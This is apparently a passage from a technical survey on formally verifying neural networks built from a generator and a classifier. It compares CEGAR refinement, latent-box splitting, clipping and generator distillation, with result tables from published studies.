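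### What the loop guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove that for any S-shaped function and any point off its curve and strictly inside the input range, some bound with two linear segments passes through the curve at τ and separates the point from the whole curve. Their slope rules always produce such a bound.

Each refinement keeps the relaxed problem sound and excludes the spurious counterexample that triggered it. If the loop reports that the property holds, it does hold, at least in exact arithmetic.

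*Bounding a Generator and a Classifier as One Network* doesn't prove that the refinement loop stops. Excluding one point doesn't necessarily exclude nearby points. For example, after the refinement at t = 0, the bounds rule out an output of 0.42 for input 0, but they still allow an output of 0.513 for input 0.1, where the true value is 0.525. A later round can correct this and leave a smaller error elsewhere. Small errors may not matter if the true margin is comfortably positive, but a margin close to zero may need a great many bounds. In the experiments, a time limit ended the search.

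Wu and colleagues also mention a separate result that verification is decidable for networks with a single sigmoid layer, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer. Their composed networks have only one such layer, but they consider that the procedure requires too much computation to use.

The loop is also better suited to proving a property than to refuting one. It reports a real counterexample only if every sigmoid output in the assignment lies on its curve, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 sigmoid outputs. A solver that uses linear bounds will rarely return such an assignment. Running the assignment's latent point through the real generator and classifier is an extra check that takes little compute. The real network may mislabel the resulting image even if some of the assignment's pixel values are wrong.

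### Why adding fine bounds at the start does worse

Wu and colleagues put two-piece or three-piece bounds on every sigmoid from the start, but these rarely did better than straight lines. On all six MNIST pairs, CEGAR certified a larger mean radius than either version, exceeding the better of the two by 0.009 to 0.021.

One likely reason is that CEGAR needs fewer case splits. It adds at most 90 bent bounds for one digit in its first two rounds, instead of 1,568, and for the smallest pair it needed 1.5 rounds on average at the largest radius it proved. CEGAR can often leave a saturated background pixel with straight lines, because the pixel's value may never be wrong enough to cause a violation.

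Evenly spaced pieces may have no bend near the input where the solver exploits the relaxation. CEGAR adds a bend at exactly that input, so that the bound touches the curve there. It adds the bend only on the side of the curve where the error is.

### How much larger the certified radii became

Wu and colleagues compared three verifiers on generators of sheared MNIST digits and foggy CIFAR-10 photographs. The simplest is a single pass of DeepPoly/CROWN. The branch-and-bound version bounds the sigmoids with the same straight lines but uses Marabou to handle the ReLUs exactly. The third, CEGAR, adds refinement to the branch-and-bound version.

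This is the same test that produced the single-pass results given earlier. It used 100 images for each pair of networks and raised the latent radius δ in steps of 0.02. Each proof attempt was limited to 20 minutes, and δ stopped rising when the verifier could neither prove nor disprove the property. The table gives the mean of the largest radii proved and the average time each search-based verifier took at its own largest radius. Numbers such as 32–32 are the sizes of a classifier's hidden layers.

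| Generator and classifier | Single pass, δ | Branch and bound, δ | CEGAR, δ | Branch and bound, time (s) | CEGAR, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 hidden ReLUs, 32–32 | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 7.8 | 84.1 |
| MNIST, 400 hidden ReLUs, 32–32 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.118 | 20.4 | 114.8 |
| MNIST, 200 hidden ReLUs, 64–32 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.150 | 16.4 | 120.6 |
| MNIST, 400 hidden ReLUs, 64–32 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 60.8 | 191.6 |
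| MNIST, 200 hidden ReLUs, 128–64 | 0.099 | 0.135 | 0.146 | 41.3 | 186.9 |
| MNIST, 400 hidden ReLUs, 128–64 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 75.7 | 163.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 × 1 filters, first classifier | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 33.5 | 140.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 filters, first classifier | 0.131 | 0.180 | 0.194 | 13.7 | 112.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 × 1 filters, second classifier | 0.176 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 16.0 | 57.7 |
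| CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 filters, second classifier | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 7.9 | 140.2 |

CEGAR had the largest mean radius every time, but most of the improvement over a single pass came from handling the ReLUs exactly. Branch and bound raised the mean radius by 25% to 41%, and refinement then added another 5% to 13%. On the first MNIST pair, branch and bound accounted for 0.035 of the total gain of 0.053, and refinement accounted for 0.018. On the first CIFAR-10 pair, branch and bound accounted for 0.054 and refinement for 0.014.

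The radius rises in steps of 0.02, so a gain of 0.018 is slightly less than one step per image. The smallest gain, from 0.116 to 0.122, is less than a third of a step.

These gains are small compared with how much the certified radius varies between images. Its standard deviation is about 0.06 on the first MNIST pair and 0.15 on the first CIFAR-10 pair. All the verifiers ran on the same images, so this variation doesn't mean that the gains are due to chance. CEGAR's first proof attempt also solves the same problem as the branch-and-bound version, so CEGAR should rarely do worse on any image. But Wu and colleagues don't report the differences for each image, so it isn't clear whether most images gained a little or a few gained a lot.

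The benefit of refinement seems uneven, judging by the number of rounds. The last MNIST pair needed 0.6 rounds on average at the largest radius proved, so at least 40 of the 100 images needed no refinement at that radius. The first CIFAR-10 pair averaged 4.5 rounds with a standard deviation of 9.2, so a few images needed far more than the rest.

Wu and colleagues call the extra running time moderate. CEGAR took between 2 and 18 times as long as branch and bound on average, though it usually worked at a larger radius, where proofs are harder. All the averages were under 200 seconds. More time wouldn't always have let branch and bound match CEGAR, because it cannot continue after finding a spurious counterexample.

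### Refinement on top of PRIMA

Refinement can start from any sound relaxation. Wu and colleagues tested it with a tighter one by replacing the separate lines for each sigmoid with PRIMA's joint bounds on groups of activations. They used the sigmoid classifiers from PRIMA's tests, with pixel-wise balls as input sets and no generator. Each proof attempt was limited to 30 minutes and 16 processor threads. The times are averages over the images proved robust.

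| Classifier | PRIMA, images proved | With CEGAR, images proved | PRIMA, time (s) | With CEGAR, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 52 | 65 | 106.5 | 119.5 |
| 9 × 100 | 57 | 96 | 136.0 | 323.7 |
| 6 × 200 | 65 | 75 | 197.9 | 260.7 |
| Convolutional | 56 | 63 | 100.5 | 157.8 |

On three of the networks, refinement proved 7 to 13 more images robust. On the 9 × 100 network, the count rose from 57 to 96, but Shi and colleagues later tested GenBaB on a sigmoid network of this size and found that at most 92 of 100 images could be robust. Unless the two tests used different weights, images or radii, at least four of the 96 proofs must be wrong. PRIMA proved 57 images robust in one test and 56 in the other, which suggests that the set-ups were similar. Any error could lie in the software rather than the theorems, but this result is a poor basis for judging the method.

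Refinement added little when it followed a stronger verifier. On 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, α,β-CROWN alone proved 29. Running PRIMA with CEGAR on the problems it left unsolved raised the total to 30 and the average time from 13 to 83 seconds. α,β-CROWN hadn't used up its five minutes on any of these problems, which suggests that it had no way to continue once its initial sigmoid bounds failed, though GenBaB later added one.

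### Use after 2022

Marabou kept the method in a "CEGAR Solver" module that runs on top of the main engine, as Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*. The module supports only sigmoid and tanh, although they say it could be extended to other activations. It doesn't support softmax, which Wu and colleagues had named in 2022 as a possible extension.

Marabou 2.0 still supports sigmoid and tanh less fully than ReLUs. Its complete search procedure doesn't cover them, so it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer even with unlimited time. Marabou can produce proof certificates that a separate program can check, but not for networks with these activations, so anyone relying on a CEGAR proof has to trust the solver.

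The *Marabou 2.0* paper also lists plans for incremental solving, which would speed up runs on a series of similar problems. This would suit CEGAR well because refinement only removes possibilities, so any combination of ReLU cases that the solver has ruled out in one round stays impossible in the next.

*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) tunes sigmoid bounds without using refinement. It derives a formula that links the slope of a tangent bound to its height, so that an optimiser can tune the line for the property being verified. This can improve the starting relaxation, but the bound is still a straight line, so it can't exclude points like (0, 0.42).

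Other verifiers could use the two-segment bounds without copying Marabou's search. Wu and colleagues show how to write each bound with a leaky ReLU, an activation that multiplies negative inputs by a constant and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the worked example, the constant would be 0.25/0.1205, or about 2.07. The encoding also needs an extra input variable for the distance between the sigmoid's output and its bound. This encoding would turn the refined problem into an ordinary piecewise-linear network, which verifiers built on standard machine-learning software could process. Wu and colleagues didn't test this and left it for future work.

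## When does splitting the latent box help?

CEGAR tightens the bounds on individual sigmoids, while input splitting cuts the latent box into smaller boxes and bounds the composed network over each one separately. Most neurons in the generator and classifier depend on several latent numbers, so a single cut can narrow the input ranges of thousands of neurons.

### The procedure

The verifier keeps a list of unsettled boxes, which at first contains only the whole latent box, and repeats these steps:

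1. Take a box from the list and compute a lower bound on every margin over it.
2. If every bound is positive, the label holds throughout the box, so drop it.
3. Otherwise, run some latent points from the box through the real generator and classifier. If any of them is a counterexample, report it and stop.
4. If no such point turns up, cut the box in two along one coordinate and put both halves on the list.

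When the list is empty, the property holds. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". A good point to try in step 3 is the corner where the linear lower bound is smallest, which the verifier already has from step 1.

The pieces must cover the whole box. Suppose a verifier splits the range [−1, 1] at zero but stores the halves as [−1, −0.001] and [0.001, 1]. It could prove both halves and still miss a counterexample at zero. Overlap only wastes time, so the halves can safely share the face where they meet.

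### Why smaller boxes give tighter bounds

Both ReLUs in the earlier generator p = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) are unstable when z ranges from −1 to 1. Splitting this range at z = 0 makes them stable. On the left half, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs −z, so p = −z. On the right half, p = z. The network is linear on each half, so linear bounds are exact. Even interval propagation is exact here, and its lower bound on the margin 1.2 − p rises from −0.8 over the whole range to the true minimum of 0.2 on each half.

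A cut can help even if it isn't exactly at the bend, z = 0. With z between −1 and 0.9, CROWN's slopes gave the margin p + 0.1 a lower bound of −0.8. Suppose we cut this interval at its midpoint, z = −0.05. On the left the network is linear, and the bound is 0.15. On the right both ReLUs are still unstable, but z now reaches only 0.05 below zero, and the bound is 0.05. Both bounds are positive, so one cut completes the proof without optimising the slopes.

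Splitting helps with sigmoids because it narrows their input ranges. In the two-pixel example with p_1 = σ(4z) and p_2 = σ(−4z), the margin p_1 + p_2 − 0.85 had a lower bound of −0.05, and CEGAR had to add six bounds to prove the margin positive. After a split at z = 0, each half has one sigmoid with inputs from 0 to 4 and the other with inputs from −4 to 0. With the best tangents, the lower bound on each half is about 0.009, which proves the margin positive. With tangents at the midpoint of each input range, the lower bound is −0.02, but splitting each half again raises the lowest of the four bounds to about 0.10.

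The same cut narrows the ranges of both sigmoids because both depend on z. For a generated digit, one latent cut could narrow the ranges of all 784 output sigmoids, whereas GenBaB splits them one at a time.

Splitting is certain to finish if the true margin is at least some m > 0 everywhere in the latent box and the bound on any smaller box, with longest side w, is too low by at most Cw for some constant C. Every box with sides shorter than m/C then gets a positive bound. If the original box has k sides of length W, the verifier needs roughly (CW/m)^k boxes in the worst case. With k = 8, halving m multiplies that number by 2⁸ = 256. If the margin is zero at some point, no box containing that point can get a positive bound, so splitting never finishes.

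### Choosing the coordinate

The simplest rule splits the box along its longest side. In a learned perturbation set, all sides start with the same length, so this rule splits along each coordinate in turn, including any that don't affect the generator's output.

The verifier ReluVal avoids such wasted cuts by cutting the coordinate with the largest "smear", which is the gradient of the output with respect to that coordinate times the width of its interval (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*). A coordinate that doesn't affect the output has a gradient of zero, and so a smear of zero.

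But a coordinate can change the output a great deal without loosening the bound. Take the margin

2z_1 + ReLU(z_2) − 0.5z_2 + 2.1,

with both latent numbers between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.1. If the ReLU's lower line has slope 1, the bound is −0.4, and all of the error comes from z_2. A cut at z_2 = 0 would finish the proof. The smear is 4 for z_1 and 1 for z_2, however, so ReluVal's rule cuts z_1 first, and the half where z_1 is negative still has a bound of −0.4.

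Another approach is to try cutting the box in half along each coordinate, estimate the bounds on the resulting halves, and keep the cut with the best result. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a rule like this that uses a fast formula for the estimates. Eight latent numbers require 16 estimates per cut, which is practical, whereas 784 pixels would require 1,568.

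Geng and colleagues choose how to cut a box based on why it is unsettled. A "mixed" box contains both safe and unsafe points, so no bound can prove the whole box safe or unsafe. A "loose" box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the bounds are too wide to show which. For a single label certificate, a mixed box means the property is false. The distinction matters more when the aim is to map which part of a region is safe, as in their work on camera-based steering controllers. They cut mixed boxes along the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe states, and loose boxes along the coordinate that most changes the controller's actions in simulation.

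They tested this on a cart that balances a pole, using a generator with no latent inputs, so they split only the ranges of the four numbers describing the cart and pole. Within a fixed time limit, their rule left 8.18% of the starting states undecided, compared with 21.88% when they bisected every coordinate.

### What splitting costs

With 128 bins per coordinate, two coordinates need 128² = 16,384 cells, four need about 268 million, and eight need about 7 × 10¹⁶. Adaptive splitting can use far fewer because it stops splitting a box, even a large one, once its bound is positive, but the number of cells still grows with dimension. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that can split either inputs or ReLUs, attributes this growth to interactions between inputs. Splitting one input often helps little until the verifier has split several others too.

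Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can use a graphics processor to bound tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. Test results in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) imply that it handled about 25,000 boxes per second on a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. At that rate, 268 million boxes would take about three hours, and 7 × 10¹⁶ would take about 90,000 years. A deep image generator has many more neurons, so each box would take longer.

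Analysing several control steps together also adds inputs. In the braking problem of Cai and colleagues, the generator takes four latent numbers and the distance to the obstacle, so one step has six inputs including the car's speed. Three steps have 14 if each has its own latent numbers, and halving every input once would then create 16,384 boxes. This may be partly why they couldn't go beyond three steps.

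### Cutting the box or fixing neurons

Branch and bound can also split on neurons, as GenBaB does. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a subproblem as a part of the input box together with a set of ReLUs whose cases are fixed. Input splitting shrinks that part of the box, while neuron splitting adds a ReLU to the set.

Input splitting has several advantages for composed networks. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), which introduced the BaB-input algorithm, notes that every piece is still a box, so the verifier can bound it the same way as the original. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) adds that a smaller box makes it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer, whereas fixing a ReLU may not tighten those in earlier layers.

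Input splitting also works with any activation. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting activations can't give a complete verifier for sigmoid or tanh, though it can improve the bounds.

Splitting neurons works better than splitting the latent box when a ReLU's bend runs diagonally across the box. Consider ReLU(z_1 − z_2), with both latent numbers between −1 and 1. It bends along the line z_1 = z_2, and splitting the neuron into its active and inactive cases removes the error. Splitting the box along its coordinates always leaves some boxes that the diagonal crosses. In such a box of side w, the ReLU's upper line is too high by up to w/2. Halving both coordinates n times reduces this error to 1/2ⁿ but leaves 2ⁿ boxes on the diagonal. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* similarly notes that one ReLU split can restrict several inputs at once.

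Neuron splitting also has an exponential worst case, which Zhou and colleagues give as 2^U cases for U unstable ReLUs. But a search rarely has to visit every case, so neuron splitting can be fast even when the network's dimensions seem to favour input splitting. Wu and colleagues' solver searched through ReLU cases and took only 7.8 seconds on average for the smallest MNIST pair they tested, which has 264 hidden ReLUs and only eight latent numbers.

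For pixel inputs, the literature favours splitting neurons over splitting the input. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for high-dimensional data such as images, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splits for the same reason. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* also recommends ReLU splits for large networks. Large image classifiers usually have large inputs too, but a generator can have tens of thousands of neurons and only four inputs.

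Input splitting is most promising when there are few latent numbers and their ranges are wide enough to make many neurons unstable. Neuron splitting is the better choice when there are dozens of latent numbers, or when the proof depends on a few ReLUs.

### Steering an aircraft along a runway

The aircraft-taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues combines a fixed grid with adaptive splitting. The composed network takes two latent numbers along with the aircraft's sideways position, from −11 to 11 metres, and its heading error, from −30 to 30 degrees. The grid divides the position and heading ranges into 128 bins each, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree.

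The grid didn't divide the latent numbers, so for each cell the verifier had to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any latent point could produce. A grid that also divided the latent numbers just as finely would have had 268 million cells.

The controller estimates the position p and heading error θ from the generated image, then steers by the angle −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and colleagues searched for the extreme angles with branch and bound, using a modified version of DeepZ to bound each box. To find a minimum, branch and bound compares the lowest bound among the remaining boxes with the lowest angle found at an actual point. It keeps splitting boxes until the two agree to within a tolerance, here 0.0001. Each cell needed one search for the minimum and one for the maximum, or 32,768 searches in all.

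The searches covered only the latent range from −0.8 to 0.8, which avoids the artefacts near the edges. This smaller square has 64% of the original latent area, so the guarantees don't cover images from the other 36%. By the paper's recall measure, the generator captured the training images about as well over the smaller square as over the full one.

The next stage uses the steering ranges to compute where the aircraft can go. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels. For each cell, the equations of motion give a rectangle of possible next states, and the analysis treats every cell that overlaps the rectangle as reachable. The latent numbers can take any permitted values at each step, so the guarantees hold however the view changes between steps, provided the generator can produce each image.

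The two taxiing guarantees come from different searches over these cells:

- **Staying on the runway.** The edges are 10 metres either side of the centreline. The analysis marks every cell beyond them as a failure, then works backwards, marking any cell from which a marked cell is reachable. The unmarked cells are safe. They include every position on the runway, as long as the heading error is fairly small. The undecided cells on the runway are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn.
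- **Moving to the centre.** Here the analysis works forwards from every runway position with a heading error below 10 degrees. After 16 seconds the set of reachable cells stops changing, so the aircraft not only reaches the central region but also stays there.

The tolerance was so small that the bounds on the networks can't have been the main source of imprecision. This fits Cai and colleagues' later finding that the analysis lost precision when it separated the steering command from the aircraft's state. More splitting inside the cells would therefore have helped very little.

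### Discarding the part already proved

Ordinary input splitting divides the whole box if the linear lower bound is negative anywhere in it, even though the bound may be positive over most of the box. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, keeps only the part where the bound isn't positive.

For the same margin, p + 0.1, with z between −1 and 0.9, CROWN's lower bound is 0.1 − z. This is positive for every z below 0.1, so only the range from 0.1 to 0.9 remains to be checked. Both ReLUs are stable there and the margin is z + 0.1, which is at least 0.2, so the proof is complete without any cuts.

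With more coordinates, the unproved part usually isn't a box. Let z_1 and z_2 lie between −1 and 1, and suppose the verifier has shown that

margin ≥ 2z_1 + z_2 + 1.

The points still to check satisfy 2z_1 + z_2 + 1 ≤ 0. They form a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, 1). Zhou and colleagues use this region in two ways.

*Relaxed clipping* replaces the part of the box where the inequality holds with the smallest box that contains it. Since z_2 is at least −1, the inequality can hold only if z_1 ≤ 0, so clipping removes the right half of the original box. A simple formula gives the new limit for each coordinate. The verifier then updates the neurons' ranges from linear bounds it has already stored. In one example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per box, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds from scratch.

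*Complete clipping* uses the triangle itself to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. Suppose a ReLU's input is z_1 + z_2. The ReLU is unstable over the clipped box, where its input ranges from −2 to 1, but the input never exceeds 0 over the triangle. The ReLU therefore always outputs zero on the triangle and needs no relaxation.

To find such limits, the method adds the constraint to the quantity it is bounding, with an adjustable weight β. For a lower bound on a·z + c subject to g·z + h ≤ 0, it computes

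max over β ≥ 0 of (min over the box of [a·z + c + β(g·z + h)]).

Every β gives a valid bound, because the added term is never positive at points that satisfy the constraint. The inner minimum has a simple formula, and the best β is either zero or a value from a short list, so the method can find it by sorting the list instead of running a general optimiser. With several constraints, the method adjusts one weight at a time. On one collision-avoidance problem, it took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a standard linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

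When a classifier has ten classes, a part of the latent box that is proved against one rival class may still be unproved against another, so the verifier can discard a part completely only if all nine margins are positive there.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three sets of verification-competition problems that α,β-CROWN normally solves by input splitting. In the table, relaxed clipping includes a change that clips boxes after splitting them instead of before. Times are totals for the properties proved.

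| Problems | Method | Boxes | Time (s) | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable controllers (lsnc) | No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 | 40 |
| | Relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 | 40 |
| | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 | 40 |
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | No clipping | 7.2 million | 281 | 138 |
| | Relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 | 139 |
| | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 | 139 |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | No clipping | 4.4 million | 1,581 | 194 |
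| | Relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 | 194 |
| | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 | 194 |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest boxes, but it spent longer on each one. On the stable controllers, it cut the number of boxes by 96% but the time by only 27%. On the computer-systems problems, it took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three sets.

The benefits were greater on harder control problems. Zhou and colleagues report that verifying a cart-pole controller with four inputs took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping. For a quadrotor with six inputs, α,β-CROWN alone did not finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping about 22. On a larger region for the same quadrotor, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. None of these networks contains an image generator,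 but the quadrotor results show that verification can take days even with six inputs when the region is large.

### From 16 latent numbers to 64

Some composed networks have many more latent numbers. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) study a radio system in which an encoder compresses an image into 16 to 64 numbers, a decoder rebuilds the image from the received numbers, and a classifier labels the result. Their framework, VSCAN, joins the three networks, and they use it to try to prove that the label stays correct despite blur in the original image, ordinary radio noise and deliberate interference.

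A separate network generates the interference from random numbers called triggers. VSCAN computes the range of interference on each latent number and builds a box containing every combination of values within those ranges. It then gives the box and the joined network to an existing verifier, either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

The main test had 600 properties, half on small pictures of clothing and half on CIFAR-10. VSCAN proved 263 of them, or 44%. With α,β-CROWN, it found counterexamples to 291, 232 of them on CIFAR-10.

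Even a full set of proofs wouldn't have covered every trigger. Le and colleagues tested ten trigger intervals per image, and their formula applies the same interval to every trigger coordinate. For the clothing pictures, the intervals run from [−1, −0.8] to [0.8, 1]. With 16 coordinates, this gives ten blocks along the diagonal of the trigger box, which together fill 10⁻¹⁵ of its volume. Each proof is valid for its own block, but covering the whole box at that resolution would take 10¹⁶ blocks.

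A separate experiment varied the number of latent numbers, with 300 properties for each size:

| Latent numbers | Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | NeuralSAT | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 16 | α,β-CROWN | 98 | 107 | 95 |
| 32 | NeuralSAT | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 32 | α,β-CROWN | 13 | 98 | 189 |
| 64 | NeuralSAT | 1 | 94 | 205 |
| 64 | α,β-CROWN | 1 | 91 | 208 |

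The table doesn't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that small latent spaces are more secure. As the latent space grew, the number of counterexamples fell slightly, and almost all of the properties that could no longer be proved timed out instead. The larger systems may be just as robust but harder to verify. With stronger noise, by contrast, the number of properties that NeuralSAT proved fell from 81 to 35, and the number of counterexamples rose from 66 to 125.

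Dimension probably explains part of the drop in proofs, but the experiment also compared different trained systems, because each latent size needed its own encoder, decoder and interference network. The limit on interference applied to each latent number separately, so if the limits are similar, the corners of the noise box are twice as far from its centre with 64 numbers as with 16. This can make more neurons unstable.

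The box may also overstate the interference more in larger latent spaces. It treats the noise on each latent number as independent, but the interference network produces them together. That network appears to have hidden layers of 32 neurons. If so, its 64 outputs can vary in at most 32 independent directions around any one trigger, while the box allows 64.

The exponential growth in the number of boxes from input splitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even with 16 latent numbers, halving each one's range once would create 65,536 boxes. Le and colleagues don't say whether the verifiers split inputs or neurons on these problems. The choice of verifier clearly matters, because NeuralSAT proved 52 more properties than α,β-CROWN with 16 latent numbers. A cleaner test would use a single decoder with 64 latent numbers and apply noise to 16, 32 and then all 64 of them, keeping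 the total noise strength the same.

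## Can the generator be changed or bypassed to make bounding easier?

Refinement and splitting use more computation to bound the same composed network. A designer can instead make the network easier to bound, either by choosing a simpler generator or by starting the proof at a layer after the image. Both changes affect what the proof covers. Replacing the generator changes the set of images covered, but the proof still applies to the original classifier. If the classifier is retrained, the proof applies to the retrained version, so that is the one to deploy.

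### Distilling the generator

For their taxiing proof, Katz and colleagues distilled a large convolutional generator into a smaller, fully connected network with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, which they trained to produce the same images. They had first trained the convolutional generator as half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The other half, a discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real, and the generator learns to raise that estimate for the images it produces.

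The small network learned by minimising

(1/N) Σ_i [ ‖G_conv(z_i, s_i) − G_small(z_i, s_i)‖₁ − λD(G_small(z_i, s_i), s_i) ], with λ = 0.007.

Here s_i is the aircraft's position and heading, z_i is a latent point, and D is the discriminator's probability. The first term sums the pixel differences between the two generators' images, and the second rewards images that look real.

Katz and colleagues also tried training the small network against the discriminator alone, with no images to copy. The resulting generator drew only the gaps between the centreline's dashes, a fault they later found with their recall measure. This failure, called mode collapse, is common in GANs because the discriminator scores each image separately. An image of a gap is realistic, so a network that always draws gaps can score well.

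The copying term prevents this. Suppose the convolutional generator draws a dash that brightens six pixels by 0.5 each. If the small network leaves out the dash, the copying term rises by 3, while the other term can change by at most 0.007. The small network therefore has to reproduce the dash, although it can't learn any variety that the convolutional generator lacks. For the distilled generator, even the worst-matched training image differed from its match only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

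The resulting certificate covers the original controller on the distilled generator's images. To extend it to the convolutional generator's images, a verifier would have to bound the difference between the two generators at every latent point, which requires bounding the convolutional generator itself. Katz and colleagues used that generator only as a teacher, so the practical question is whether the distilled images match real ones. Their recall measure tests this directly, though only on the training images.

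In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) include the link to real images in their proof. They also distil a convolutional GAN, with ten latent numbers, into a fully connected generator that produces 8 × 16 images. They assume that every real image lies within a distance ε of some image the generator can produce for the same state. Their proof covers everything within ε of the generated images, so the guarantee applies to the real camera if the assumption holds.

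This allowance makes the bounds looser. If ε limits each pixel separately, a backward bound falls by at least ε times the sum of the absolute pixel coefficients. With 128 pixels, coefficients of 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the drop is at least about 0.13. Ma and colleagues don't report a measured ε, and no finite set of photographs could show that the assumption holds for every state and every kind of scenery.

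Their certificates also apply to a changed controller, because they retrained it with a loss that includes the verifier's bounds. The guarantee over starting states is statistical. They ran the verifier on 2,000 random starting states, and their formula implies that even if all passed, this would show with 95% confidence only that at least 97% of starting states are safe.

Better verifiers have made distillation less necessary. In their braking problem, Cai and colleagues kept a convolutional generator with four transposed convolutions and a tanh output. Its layer sizes imply about 46,000 ReLUs, compared with 1,024 in the distilled taxiing generator. α,β-CROWN could still bound up to three control steps.

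Another option is to change the latent set without changing either network. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) label each latent point with the control action for its image, then enclose the points for each action in a convex polytope. The certificate still applies to the original controller on the decoder's images, but the set has a clearer meaning, such as "scenes that call for a left turn".

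### A generator designed for the verifier

Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, design the generator for verification from the start. Theirs is a flow, a network that can run backwards to recover the latent point from the image. Its main building block splits the input into two parts, x_1 and x_2, and outputs

y_1 = x_1 and y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1),

where m is a small ReLU network. To invert the block, one subtracts m(y_1) from y_2. The whole flow is piecewise linear, so ordinary verifiers accept it.

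These blocks also leave volumes unchanged, and the flow's other layers scale all volumes by the same factor, so the most probable latent points produce the most probable images. With a suitable distribution over latent points, the most probable 1% of images come from a simple set, the points whose absolute coordinates sum to at most some r. A latent radius then indicates how probable an image is, which it doesn't in most generators, although the probabilities are those of the trained flow and not of the real world.

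The drawback of an invertible generator is its large latent space, because an invertible network needs as many inputs as outputs. Even for handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, the flow has 100 latent numbers, far too many for input splitting to cover.

Abu Zaid and colleagues joined flows to classifiers with up to 15 layers and checked that every image from a given latent set got the label 0. ERAN, run with zonotopes, and Marabou both finished within seconds, and their running times grew linearly with classifier depth. With a larger latent set, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a problem that ERAN proved in 20 milliseconds. The researchers verified only part of the set of most typical images, because the full set isn't a zonotope. A backward linear bound could cover the full set by subtracting r times the largest absolute latent coefficient. The certificates apply to the original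 classifier, on images from a specially built generator.

### Attaching the classifier to the latent space

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes AuditAI, a framework whose proof bypasses the image. An encoder turns a photograph into a latent point, which both the generator and a small classifier take as input. The verifier only has to bound the classifier, which has five fully connected layers, so the generator can be any size. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use large GANs trained on faces, towers, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs.

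The training loss is a weighted sum of three losses. One trains the classifier to label images correctly, another trains the generative model, and the third makes labels easier to certify. To compute the third, the method bounds the class scores over a set of latent points around each training image's own point. It then applies the usual classification loss to the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. Reducing this loss makes the classifier more robust and its bounds tighter. The bounds come from CROWN-IBP, which combines interval propagation with a backward linear pass.

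The table gives the verified error, which is the share of test images without a certificate for the correct label. The latent radius ε is measured in each generator's own units.

| Task and variation | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in X-rays | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Fracture in X-rays | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Eyeglasses, changing pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
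| Eyeglasses, changing expression | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Vegetation on towers, changing clouds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Vegetation on towers, changing brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

All of these tasks have two classes. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a verified error of 0.5, so the results at ε = 2.0 are close to useless. The results at ε = 1.0 are much better, and the images they cover are also plausible. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed people pairs of real and generated X-rays, they couldn't tell them apart for ε up to 1.0, but picked out the real one more than 70% of the time at 4.0 and above.

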